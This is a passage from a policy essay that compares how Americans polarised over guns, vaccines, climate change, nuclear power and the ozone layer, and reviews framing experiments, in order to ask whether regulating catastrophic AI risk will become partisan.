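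In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013), Kahan used the HPV case to warn against treating childhood vaccination as another partisan issue. He said in a statement reposted by Science 2.0 that there were few vocal opponents and that no recognisable segment of the population shared their hostility.

COVID-19 vaccination became a partisan issue. The Trump administration had paid for the vaccines' rapid development, and regulators authorised the first in December 2020, so Republicans could have claimed them as their president's achievement. By the summer of 2021, however, the share of Democrats vaccinated was roughly 30 percentage points higher than the share of Republicans. President Biden didn't announce his vaccine mandate for large employers until that September, so it cannot have caused the gap, though it may have entrenched it. Leaders of the two parties had already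 spent 2020 fighting over business closures and masks.

When Trump recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of the crowd booed. This doesn't fit well with a simple theory that people take their cues from political elites, though Republicans were also hearing from broadcasters and other politicians who disliked the vaccines. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* describes American research that suggests the media played a part. In both parties, people who reasoned better tended to hold fewer false beliefs about COVID-19, but the link was weaker among Republicans. Once researchers accounted for which media people trusted, the difference between the parties disappeared for false beliefs and willingness to be vaccinated, but not for how dangerous people thought the virus was.

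### Climate change

Climate change used to be a less partisan subject. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that warming was under way, and George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to act on it. In 1992 Bush signed the United Nations climate treaty, which set no binding limits on emissions. American oil, coal and car companies campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding limits.

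Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that in 2001, 72 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans attributed rising temperatures more to human pollution than to natural changes. By March 2026 the figures were 90 and 28 per cent, and the party gap had grown from 20 points to 62. Of that 42-point increase, 24 points came from the decline among Republicans and 18 from the rise among Democrats.

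The gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change varies with the question. Muhlenberg College (2025) found that 94 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans saw solid evidence that temperatures were rising, a gap of 42 points. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that three-quarters of Democrats and 21 per cent of Republicans say the cause is mostly human activity, a gap of 54 points. Pew's figures are lower than Gallup's partly because Pew allows people to say they are unsure. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans in the same survey wanted more federal action, and that this gap has not fallen below 51 points in a decade.

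Republicans are more willing to accept that the Earth is warming than that people are causing it. Solution aversion could explain this, since human causes point to limits on fossil fuels while natural ones do not. Distrust of experts could also explain it, because people can notice a hot summer themselves but depend on experts for the evidence that humans are the cause.

Political leaders probably did much to widen the gap between the parties on climate change. The sociologist Riley Dunlap concluded that members of each party were following their own politicians, according to a summary of his report in Big Think's *Gallup Analysis*. After Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, released the film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, Democrats' worry rose in the next Gallup survey, while most Republicans, on Big Think's reading, remained unmoved. *Republicans In the United States Show Greater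 Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025) lists two explanations that researchers have offered besides leaders and conservative think tanks: a clash with values opposed to government intervention, and the wish to affirm one's group.

Part of the change may also come from shifts in who calls themselves a Republican. If 52 of every 100 Republicans believed in human-caused warming in 2001, and 25 of those believers later left the party, 27 of the remaining 75, or 36 per cent, would be believers, although nobody had changed their mind. Gallup interviews different people each year, so its polls cannot separate such departures from changes of opinion.

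Republicans' views on how to address climate change have shifted separately from their views of the danger. Pew found no change since 2016 in the share who blame human activity. But a majority now say the country should prioritize fossil fuels, which Pew Research Center (2026) describes as a reversal of their position in 2020. If Republicans doubted the danger mainly because they disliked the remedy, their doubt should have grown as they turned against wind and solar power. But so few believed in the danger already that the share may have had little room to fall.

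Republican politicians have also accepted measures that don't address the cause of warming. Bayes and colleagues note that Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Greg Abbott of Texas funded large projects to protect their states from extreme weather, without directly acknowledging a need to address climate change. Protections such as sea walls don't restrict anyone's use of fuel. Republicans also differ by age on what causes warming. About four in ten of those under 30 blame human activity, compared with 8 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

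### Does scientific knowledge narrow the gap?

In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested whether people who know more science are more worried about climate change and closer to agreement with each other, as they should be if doubt comes from not understanding the science. A nationally representative sample of 1,540 American adults rated the risk from climate change from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme). They also answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and 14 mathematical word problems.

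People who scored higher on scientific knowledge and numeracy were very slightly less worried about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09 respectively. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Do people with higher levels of "science aptitude" see more risk* reports that the less worried half of the public answered 12.6 of 22 questions correctly on average, and the more worried half answered 12.3.

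Values made a far larger difference. People who scored in the top half on both hierarchy and individualism rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while people in the bottom half on both rated it at 7.4. Party alone could not account for this gap, because the typical member of the first group was only slightly conservative and was an independent who leaned Republican.

Within each group, people with higher test scores tended to hold the group's usual view slightly more strongly. The correlation between scores and concern was −0.12 among hierarchical individualists and 0.08 among egalitarians who favoured collective provision. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the highest scorers, as it was for nuclear power. Kahan and colleagues suggest that people with more skill are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away evidence against it.

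This effect is modest. If answers within each group had a standard deviation of about 3 points, moving from a fairly low test score to a fairly high one (two standard deviations) would lower hierarchical individualists' ratings by about 0.7 points and raise the other group's by about 0.5. The gap between the groups, which averages more than 4 points, would grow by about 1.2. The survey is better evidence that general scientific knowledge fails to close the gap than that it widens the gap.

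Pew's 2026 figures show a similar pattern for education. Among Democrats, belief that humans cause climate change rises from 63 per cent of those with no more than a high school diploma to 90 per cent of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, about one in five believe this at every level of education. Better-educated Republicans are more likely than less-educated ones to attribute climate change to natural patterns (48 per cent against 29).

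Critics have disputed both the explanation and how far it applies. In *Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma* (2017), van der Linden, Maibach and Cook argue that culture and knowledge both matter. They cite research in which people who knew more about the climate specifically were more worried, even after accounting for their values. Kahan and Carpenter replied that the National Academy of Sciences had rejected the idea that public ignorance causes political conflict over science. The two positions are compatible if knowing general science facts, such as that electrons are smaller than atoms, has little effect on people's views of the climate, while knowing how carbon dioxide traps heat has more.

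The pattern may also be peculiar to the United States. *Truth over identity?* (2022) used surveys of 44,378 people in 21 European countries, Russia and Israel. Better-educated people there were more likely to accept climate change whatever their politics, and cultural values explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in belief. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* notes that even the American evidence covers few topics. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* found that more knowledgeable people were also more divided over immigration, but it allows for explanations other than biased reasoning.

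The claim that able people reason more selectively has held up least well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated a related experiment by Kahan's group with 2,355 Americans, who interpreted a table of invented results on subjects such as gun control. Participants did better by about 9 percentage points when the right answer suited their politics, but numerate people did better whether or not it suited them. This result does not undermine the climate survey's correlations, but it removes much of the support for Kahan's explanation of them. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* tested the same idea on climate and was inconclusive.

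A course in how language models work would probably not bring libertarians and supporters of regulation to the same view of the risk of an AI catastrophe, but there is little reason to expect it to push them much further apart.

### Nuclear power

The right worries less than the left about nuclear power, as it does about climate change, and those who have wanted to hold the technology back have mostly been Democrats. In March 2025, 74 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats favoured using nuclear power, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Overall support was 57 per cent in 1994, peaked at 62 per cent in 2010, fell below half in 2016 and had recovered to 61 per cent by 2025.

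Support for nuclear power has recovered in both parties. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found that 59 per cent of adults wanted more nuclear plants, up from 43 per cent five years earlier. Republican support had risen by 16 points to 69 per cent and Democratic support by 15 points to 52 per cent. The 17-point gap between the parties was smaller than the 30-point gap between men and women.

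In March 2026 Gallup instead asked whether the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 46 per cent said yes, including 52 per cent of Republicans and 42 per cent of Democrats. Because the wording had changed, the lower total and smaller party gap do not show that support fell or the parties converged after 2025. The same report shows that support on the 2026 wording rose from 32 per cent in 2019 to 39 per cent in 2021 and 46 per cent in 2026. In 2026, 53 per cent opposed a nuclear plant in their own area and 45 per cent favoured one, compared with 63 and 34 per cent in 2001.

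Bisconti Research (2026), a specialist pollster, reports higher support for nuclear energy, at about three-quarters of the public, and says opinion is no longer polarised, partly on the grounds that most people favour or oppose it only "somewhat". Those answers show how strongly people feel and do not contradict the gap between the parties that Gallup finds.

Worry about the climate seems to have given Democrats their own reason to accept nuclear power, which they had feared. When Pew asked people for their reasons, 40 per cent of those who favoured more plants said that nuclear power was clean or low in carbon, while the most common objection among opponents was safety. Leaders of both parties also came to support nuclear power, so Democrats did not have to side with their opponents to accept it.

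Republicans have favoured nuclear power although a federal agency must license every commercial reactor in the United States. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a law to speed up nuclear licensing, which kept the requirement for a licence. People who dislike regulation can evidently tolerate strict licensing for a technology they want. But nuclear licensing is as old as the industry, and it may be much harder to introduce licensing for AI companies that already operate without it.

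### The ozone layer

Governments controlled the chemicals that destroy ozone through binding rules, including an international treaty, without dividing the American public for long. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the science, but American regulators banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

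DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had led the industry's resistance but supported international limits in 1986. By then it had reason to expect further American rules, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too. It was also well placed to sell substitutes. Some officials in the Reagan administration opposed an agreement, but Reagan backed one, and the United States signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had firmly established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The Senate approved it 83 to 0.

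Some Republicans did object later. In 1995 the congressmen Tom DeLay and John Doolittle introduced bills to repeal or delay the ban on CFCs, and both bills failed. But in 2020 Trump signed a law to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, CFC substitutes that don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. When the Senate approved a treaty amendment on the same chemicals in 2022, 21 Republicans voted for it and 27 senators voted against. Politicians' votes are weaker evidence of public agreement than a survey would be.

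### What went with division, and whether AI shares it

| Issue | Early advocates of action | Compulsion | Demand on ordinary people | Industry's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Politicians responding to crime and assassinations | Federal laws from 1934 | Owners accept limits on their guns | Against most controls | Divided |
| HPV vaccine | Manufacturer and a women's group | Sought within months | Parents vaccinate daughters against a sexual infection | Campaigned for mandates | Divided |
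| Hepatitis B vaccine | Health officials and doctors | Through health boards | Parents vaccinate children | No divisive campaign | Little division |
| COVID-19 vaccines | A Republican administration | Federal mandates after the gap opened | Adults accept a new vaccine, some to keep a job | For vaccination | Divided |
| Climate change | Scientists, then leading Democrats | Binding limits proposed in 1997 | Changes to fuel, cars and heating | Fossil fuel firms against | Deeply divided |
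| Nuclear power | Anti-nuclear and environmental groups | Licences from the start | Little direct change | Against tighter limits | Divided, with support rising in both parties |
| Ozone | Scientists | Spray-can ban after four years | A different spray can or refrigerator | Against, then for | Little lasting division |
| AI catastrophe | Researchers and company executives | Voluntary federal testing, some state laws | Little so far | Split | Unsettled |

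Who speaks first about an issue matters less than one might expect. Scientists raised the alarm over both ozone and the climate, and a Republican administration championed the COVID-19 vaccines. In the cases that divided the public, one side's leaders or allies became the public face of the cause, as Gore did for climate change and Women in Government did for the HPV vaccine. AI has no such public face yet. Democrats have attacked AI companies or proposed rules for them, and so have Republicans such as DeSantis and Uthmeier, but one side could become identified with the cause within one election campaign.

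Early compulsion is also a poor predictor of which issues divide the public. Regulators banned CFC sprays after only four years, and almost nobody minded for long. Americans divided over climate change without any national limit on carbon. Compulsion did harm with the HPV vaccine because dozens of legislatures fought over it publicly before parents knew anything about the vaccine. AI carries some of the same risk. Federal testing is voluntary, but the stronger proposals are moving through Congress and state legislatures while most people know little about frontier models.

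The explanation that best fits the record is that regulation divides the public when it threatens a way of life. Gun laws affect an object that many owners associate with self-reliance, and limits on carbon affect how people travel and earn a living. The ozone rules restricted gases used in spray cans, which were not part of people's identity. Most controls on frontier AI are similar to the ozone rules because they fall on a few companies, though they do threaten the way of life of accelerationists and of programmers who run models on their own computers. A long pause would affect far more people if it took away tools they had come to rely on at work.

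Fossil fuel companies helped turn Republicans against climate policy, while DuPont's change of mind made the ozone treaty easier to accept. Merck's support for HPV vaccine mandates made that dispute worse, because Merck stood to profit. Some AI companies have asked for testing or even licences, while others pay for campaigns against regulation. People who suspect that rules protect large firms may see an AI company that asks for regulation as more like Merck than DuPont. DuPont was also able to change its mind partly because a substitute could do the same job without the danger, and AI has no such substitute.

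### How far seven cases can carry the argument

Seven past cases are too few to test four explanations, let alone their combinations. A historian can also think of many possible explanations and keep whichever fits. If a coin toss decided whether a feature was present in each case, the feature would have a 1 in 128 chance of matching all seven results. Someone who tried 20 such features would have about a 15 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match.

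Judging an issue's features after the public has divided over it makes it harder to tell which ones caused the division. Climate policy looks like a threat to a way of life partly because its opponents spent years describing it as one, and a determined campaign might have made even refrigerators look like a threat. Researchers also choose cases that people remember. The many hazards that regulators dealt with quietly, from lead in paint to faulty car brakes, hardly appear in this literature, so the features associated with division may also have been present in many disputes that never divided the public.

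The period also matters, because the Senate approved the ozone treaty when the parties were less hostile to each other than they are now. The same danger, with the same scientists and substitutes, might divide Americans if it were discovered today.

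## Experiments on changing the message about climate, guns, vaccines and nuclear power

Psychologists can show randomly chosen groups different versions of the same message and compare their answers, whereas historians cannot observe how the HPV dispute would have gone without Merck, or the climate dispute without Al Gore. Most of these experiments have been about climate change. They have varied the remedy a message proposes, the person who delivers it, the values it appeals to, and the political meaning of data that people have to interpret. Some of the best-known experiments reported large effects in small samples. Later experiments with thousands of participants have mostly found small effects, and most of them sorted people by party or ideology rather than by their view of the state.

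### Changing the remedy

Campbell and Kay based their case for solution aversion on four studies. One was correlational and linked Republicans' doubts about environmental science to a conflict between their values and the most familiar solutions. The other three were experiments on climate change, air pollution and crime, each with 120 to 188 participants, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*.

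*What Would Change Conservative Minds about Climate Change?* (Taylor 2015) describes an experiment in which participants read that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, expected human activity to raise temperatures by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century. They then read extracts from one of two invented speeches. In one, the speaker said that the United States could help stop climate change, and profit, by leading the world in green technology. In the other, the speaker said that the country would lead the world in restrictive emissions policies. Among Republicans, 55 per cent of those who read about green technology believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the panel expected, compared with 22 per cent of those who read about restrictions. The choice of speech made no difference to Democrats.

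A gap of 33 points is very large for such an experiment, but imprecise. Even if the climate experiment had 188 participants and half were Republicans, only about 47 Republicans would have read each speech, with 10 believers in one group and 26 in the other. The margin of error on the difference would be about 19 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 14 to 52 points. It seems more likely to be in the lower half of that range, because journals are more likely to publish a small experiment when its measured effect is large.

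Only one of the speeches promised a profit, so Republicans may have responded to its optimism as much as to the absence of regulation. Comparing the two speeches also cannot show whether regulation lowered belief or green technology raised it.

The air pollution experiment is more relevant to people who distrust the state, because it considered faith in free markets as well as party. Taylor reports that this faith helped to explain scepticism about the danger. The crime experiment was about violent home break-ins, with either looser or tighter gun laws as the proposed remedy. When the remedy was looser laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. They were resisting deregulation, so solution aversion cannot be unique to people who dislike the state.

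*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) reports four experiments on the direction of influence, which paired liberal or conservative remedies with issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ. People rated a problem as less important when they disliked the remedy and more important when they liked it, so the issue became divisive. The belief that one party's gain must be the other's loss contributed to the effect. The remedies proposed for AI catastrophe could make it a partisan subject in the same way. But the experiments measured how important people thought a problem was, not whether they believed it was real. Two of the three authors also ran the 2014 studies, and no independent team appears to have published a direct replication of those.

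The best supporting evidence from another group is older, a set of surveys and experiments involving some 5,000 Americans that Kahan and his colleagues reported in 2007. In one experiment, participants read a newspaper report of a scientific study on global warming. The science was the same in each version, but one called for stricter pollution controls and the other for more nuclear power. Individualists and hierarchs dismissed the danger less readily when the remedy was nuclear power, and those who read about pollution controls were more sceptical than similar people who had read no report. If that is right, proposing a remedy that an audience dislikes can make it more sceptical than saying nothing would.

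Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) tested the same idea in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. This time the remedy was geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Participants read an article about geoengineering, a call for tighter emissions limits, or a piece on an unrelated subject, and then all judged the same evidence on climate change. People with opposing values disagreed less about the evidence after reading about geoengineering. This is firmer evidence than Campbell and Kay's that the remedy affects how people receive the science, because the samples were much larger and the researchers measured values rather than party.

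### When the acceptable remedy is too weak

Megan Mullin, a political scientist, raised the possibility in an interview for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that campaigners should agree on a remedy first and argue about the science afterwards. But an audience may accept that the danger is real only as long as the proposed remedy is too weak to deal with it.

Among 100 Republicans like those in the 2014 climate experiment, about 22 would accept the warming projection if the remedy were regulation, and 55 if it were green technology. The additional 33 people's belief seems to depend on the remedy. If green technology proves insufficient and the speaker then asks for a carbon tax, anywhere from none to all of those 33 might start to doubt the danger again. The experiment does not show how many supporters the speaker would have gained for a remedy that works.

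The website Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* makes a related complaint about Kahan's experiment. It argues that the article given to participants misdescribed geoengineering, which even leading advocates of research on it regard as a risky last resort. The website compares cutting emissions to a car's brakes and geoengineering to its airbags, and says the article told people that airbags made braking unnecessary. It adds that geoengineering would also require international cooperation and regulation. An individualist who accepted the danger of climate change because geoengineering seemed to spare him regulation would have misunderstood what geoengineering involves.

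Kahan argued that the result cast doubt on the worry that geoengineering would breed complacency, since participants took the evidence of climate change more seriously after learning about it (Nanowerk, 2015). The experiment does show that people can become more open to evidence, but someone can agree that a study is sound without supporting limits on emissions. Nuclear power is a better case for Kahan because it does reduce emissions, so someone who accepts the danger and supports new reactors has backed a partial remedy.

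In December 2024, Bayes and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,516 Republicans comparing support for adaptation, which protects people from the effects of climate change, with support for mitigation, which reduces emissions. Half the participants answered questions about adapting to extreme weather. The other half answered the same questions with a phrase added attributing the weather to human-induced climate change. Everyone then answered questions about mitigation.

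On a scale from 1 to 7, support for adaptation policies averaged 4.59 when the questions mentioned only extreme weather and 4.23 when they also mentioned climate change. Support for mitigation policies was 4.18 in one group and 4.17 in the other. Leaving out climate change therefore raised support for adaptation and had almost no effect on support for mitigation, which is some evidence against the fear that it would make people complacent. The drop in support for adaptation when the questions mentioned climate change came from strong Republicans, whose average fell from 4.51 to 4.02, while weak Republicans hardly reacted.

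The adaptation policies in this experiment included tighter building regulations and compulsory insurance for businesses in risky places, so these Republicans were not simply rejecting state action. But the average also covered tax credits and research funding, which may have been more popular than the rules. The preference for adaptation did not extend to personal behaviour. Participants said they were less likely to buy sandbags or storm insurance than efficient light bulbs or green electricity, perhaps because the latter save money. *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation*, a later paper with two experiments, likewise concludes that the preference depends on party and on how the questions frame adaptation.

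Liability in court could be the equivalent for AI. Telling libertarians that the courts can handle AI may persuade more of them that the danger is real, without making them more willing to accept the licences or treaty that the speaker thinks it requires. Researchers could test this by first proposing liability to one group and licensing to another, and measuring belief in the danger. They would then explain to both groups why liability fails for the greatest harms, and measure belief again along with support for licensing. If belief in the liability group fell back to the level of the licensing group, the initial gain would have been of very little use.

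### Changing the messenger

The main experiment on messengers, which Kahan and his colleagues published in 2010, was about the HPV vaccine and involved 1,538 American adults. They invented several public health experts, gave each a photograph and a list of publications, and checked beforehand which values people attributed to them. Some participants read nothing about the vaccine. Others read arguments for and against making it compulsory for schoolgirls, either without named speakers or presented by the invented experts.

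Participants who read the anonymous arguments disagreed about the vaccine's risks and benefits more than those who read nothing. The disagreement grew further when the experts took the expected sides, with an egalitarian defending the vaccine and a hierarchical individualist attacking it, and shrank when they swapped sides. The arguments did not change, so the speakers' apparent values must have made the difference.

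This experiment is well designed, and its sample is large enough to take seriously. Its weakness is that the researchers could assign any opinion to any expert, whereas a campaign on AI has to find real people who distrust the state but support controls. Those people's opponents will look for reasons to say that they have changed sides. Real politicians can have some effect, since corrections of false beliefs about climate change have been most persuasive when they came from Republicans speaking against their party's interest, although the effect varied with the listener's party.

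Large tests provide less evidence that choosing the right messenger helps. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 climate messages among 31,324 Americans (a megastudy tests many messages at once against a single control group). One message described Republicans and Democrats, including Mitch McConnell and Joe Biden, celebrating a bipartisan bill at the White House, but it was not among those the researchers singled out as effective with Republicans. This may reflect the choice of event more than the effect of messengers in general, since a Republican senator on a stage with a Democratic president does not look much like an ally. Tailoring a message to its audience may also fail to repair distrust of the messenger. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a 2025 experiment by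 Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens in which messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

### Changing the values

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer popularised moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy from values that the audience holds. In an experiment published in 2013, about 300 people read an environmental message. One version stressed harm and showed ruined forests and reefs. Another stressed purity, and its pictures included dirty drinking water and a forest full of rubbish. Liberals favoured environmental protection more than conservatives did after reading about harm, but the two groups differed little after reading about purity, because conservatives had become more favourable.

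Goldwert and colleagues tested a message of this type, which described America's natural monuments as sacred and emphasized keeping them unspoiled. Among Republicans, it raised an index of financial support for climate causes by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error from 2 to 11 points. The index combined real donations with promises to move money out of banks that finance fossil fuels. Most of the other messages had little effect on Republicans.

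This result is unlikely to be luck, because the purity message had almost the same effect, 6 points, in the sample as a whole. But it still calls for caution, because testing 17 messages on three kinds of advocacy makes 51 comparisons, and even if no message worked, there would be a roughly 23 per cent chance that at least one comparison looked this strong. The more serious problem is that the similar effect in the whole sample undermines the theory. If Republicans care about purity more than Democrats do, the message should have moved them much further than everyone else.

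In 60 countries, *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) tested a message designed to appeal to conservatives by invoking authority, purity and loyalty to one's country. The message raised belief in climate change among liberals but had no clear effect on conservatives. It did not clearly raise either group's support for climate policy.

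People who use moral reframing may also be wrong about what their audience values. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked people for their most important moral value before choosing a message. Across three experiments with 3,455 participants, most liberals and most conservatives gave the same answer, care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's top value modestly increased concern about the climate and support for policy, while mismatched messages backfired among moderates and conservatives. A campaigner who assumes every conservative is moved by purity could therefore do worse than one who talks about protecting people from harm.

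Other attempts to suit a message to conservatives have had little success. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* retested the claim that conservatives respond better to comparisons with a cleaner past than to warnings about the future, and found little evidence for it in two studies. On gun laws, *Reducing Polarization on Abortion, Guns and Immigration* (2022) reports that a treatment concerning values shifted people who had started below 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 by a third of a point more than the control group, but barely affected people who had started higher. This was the only statistically significant result among 12 comparisons across the three subjects, and the odds of getting at least one such result by chance in 12 comparisons are almost even.

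Patriotic messages have done somewhat better. In Goldwert's experiment, a message that called conservation patriotic and climate change a threat to the American way of life was the most effective at getting people to write to their representatives. It multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, which would raise the share who wrote from 41 per cent to about 47. This result is for the whole sample, not Republicans alone.

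None of the 17 messages was based on liberty or limited government. Messages about purity and patriotism may appeal to religious or nationalist conservatives, but there is no particular reason to expect them to persuade libertarians, and accelerationists might be put off by talk of unspoiled nature. The evidence on moral reframing is therefore mostly about a different audience from the one that objects to state control.

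### Changing what the figures imply

Kahan and his colleagues also tested whether people read the same figures differently when the conclusion is political. In an experiment first circulated in 2013, 1,111 Americans saw a table of invented results. In one version, crime had fallen in 223 cities that banned carrying concealed handguns in public and risen in 75. In cities without a ban, it had fallen in 107 and risen in 21. The cities without a ban did better, because crime fell in 84 per cent of them and in 75 per cent of the cities with one. A hurried reader compares only 223 with 107 and decides that the ban worked.

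Other participants saw the headings reversed, so that the ban appeared to work, or saw the same numbers presented as results from a skin cream trial. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream version. On the gun version, participants were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among people with weak mathematical skills and about 45 points among those with strong skills. Kahan called this motivated numeracy, because people with strong skills seemed to do the harder calculation only when they disliked the easy answer.

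The second part of this finding did not replicate in the larger experiment by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, where the bias was much smaller and numerate people were no more prone to it than others. The bias could still matter in a close argument over test results for an AI model, but it is no reason to withhold the figures from technically skilled opponents of regulation, who should on average read them better than other people.

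### Larger tests

The largest experiment on climate messages involved 59,440 people in 63 countries. For *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) collected ideas from behavioural scientists and chose 11 with the help of expert ratings. Each participant received a message based on one of these ideas or a passage from a literary text, then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as higher carbon taxes, from 0 to 100. Participants could also do a tedious number-spotting task, and the researchers paid to plant trees in return.

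The message that used recent local disasters to make climate change seem closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points. Asking people to write a letter to a child who would read it 25 years later raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. No message increased tree planting. The average participant already believed strongly in climate change, which left limited room for improvement, but the messages did not raise policy support more among those who doubted it. Several messages raised belief among sceptics, but only the letter raised policy support across nearly the whole range of initial belief.

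Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues divided 51,224 of these participants into liberals and conservatives, using the midpoint of opinion in each country. The table gives the results for conservatives, compared with conservatives who had read the literary passage.

| Message | Belief in climate change | Policy support | Trees planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past successes of collective action | Rose | Rose | Fell |
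| Letter to a child in the future | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| Letter from one's future self | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| Recent disasters in one's own country | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
| Climate action as patriotic | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
| Frightening facts about the future | No clear change | Fell | Fell |
| Polls showing that others are worried | No clear change | No clear change | Fell |
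| Invitation to join the majority | No clear change | No clear change | Fell |
| Growing public concern | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Authority, purity and loyalty | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Agreement among scientists | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The falls in tree planting look worse than they are, because several of the messages took time to read or required people to write, and participants seem to have had less patience left for the task. Without any message, conservatives planted slightly more trees than liberals (an average of 5.09 against 5.02), although they believed less in the danger of climate change. The planting was voluntary, and they may have liked trees for reasons unrelated to the climate. Such voluntary action has no close equivalent for frontier AI, because ordinary citizens do not train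 the models.

One of the successful messages described problems that people had already solved together, including damage to the ozone layer. The ozone treaty was a binding regulation, so conservatives might have been expected to dislike the example. The message may have worked by making the problem seem solvable. The frightening message reduced conservatives' support for policy, even though it increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percentage points in the full sample. A campaigner who judged that message by how widely people shared it would miss the loss of conservative support.

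These conservatives are a poor match for Americans who oppose regulation. In many of the 60 countries, people on the right are comfortable with a strong state. The gap between the groups was also small to begin with, at 6.5 points for belief and 3.4 for policy support. The final analysis excluded more than a third of the people who completed the study, which could also have affected the results.

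A test of American opinion also found small effects. Willer, Jan Voelkel and others compared the ten most-cited strategies for communicating about climate change. Reinhart and Pobis (2026), in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, report that several changed attitudes among both Republicans and Democrats, but even the best, which stressed agreement among scientists, shifted belief by only a few percentage points. None made people more willing to donate. Willer, who had done as much as anyone to promote moral reframing, said he was open to finding that psychological techniques do not help change opinion on climate change at all.

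### From belief to support, and for how long

Messages seem to change what people believe about a problem more easily than what they want the government to do. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) told participants how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming. Among 10,527 people, this reduced misperceptions of what scientists think by almost half a standard deviation, but only slightly increased participants' own belief in climate change. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* found that similar information raised belief in the short run without making people more favourable to policy or more generous with real money. Sceptics who received the information gave lower estimates of scientists' certainty than the control group did, so some of them evidently distrusted it.

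An experiment on sceptics alone gives the clearest comparison. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 people who doubted climate change read either one of 60 newspaper articles about it or an unrelated article. The climate articles raised their belief that the problem was urgent by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a typical sceptic from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. An index that also counted policy support, personal action and donations rose by only 0.07 standard deviations, which would move the same person to about the 53rd. Ordinary journalism can therefore change what sceptics believe, but it had much less effect on their support for policy and their willingness to act or donate.

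The remedy experiments fit this pattern, since their most striking results are also about belief. Campbell and Kay found that changing the proposed remedy affects whether people accept a danger, and Kahan's group found the same with different remedies and larger samples, so the effect is probably real. It is likely well below 33 points, however, and there is little evidence that changing the remedy increases support for the one people originally disliked.

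Very few researchers have checked whether these effects last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied. That would leave about 435 people for each message and a margin of error of around 0.13 standard deviations on any comparison with the control group, about as large as some of the original effects. The review *Counteracting climate denial* describes a more demanding treatment, in which people discussed climate scenarios in organised forums. Their denial weakened for a time, but those interviewed a year later had returned to their original positions. Voelkel compares a single message to one session of physical therapy, which shows what would have to change for a lasting improvement but does not cure the patient. An AI bill can spend more than a year in Congress, so its supporters would have to keep repeating a successful message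 while opponents repeated their own. These experiments did not test the effect of repeated, competing messages.

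## What opponents of state control say about AI danger

Opponents of AI regulation have already published the arguments they would repeat against any campaign for it. Some deny that AI threatens a catastrophe. Others accept that it might, but expect state control to fail or to do more harm than AI would. Many also distrust the people who warn of the danger. These opponents include libertarians, free-market conservatives and accelerationist investors, and they write mostly for readers who share their politics.

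### Doubts about the danger

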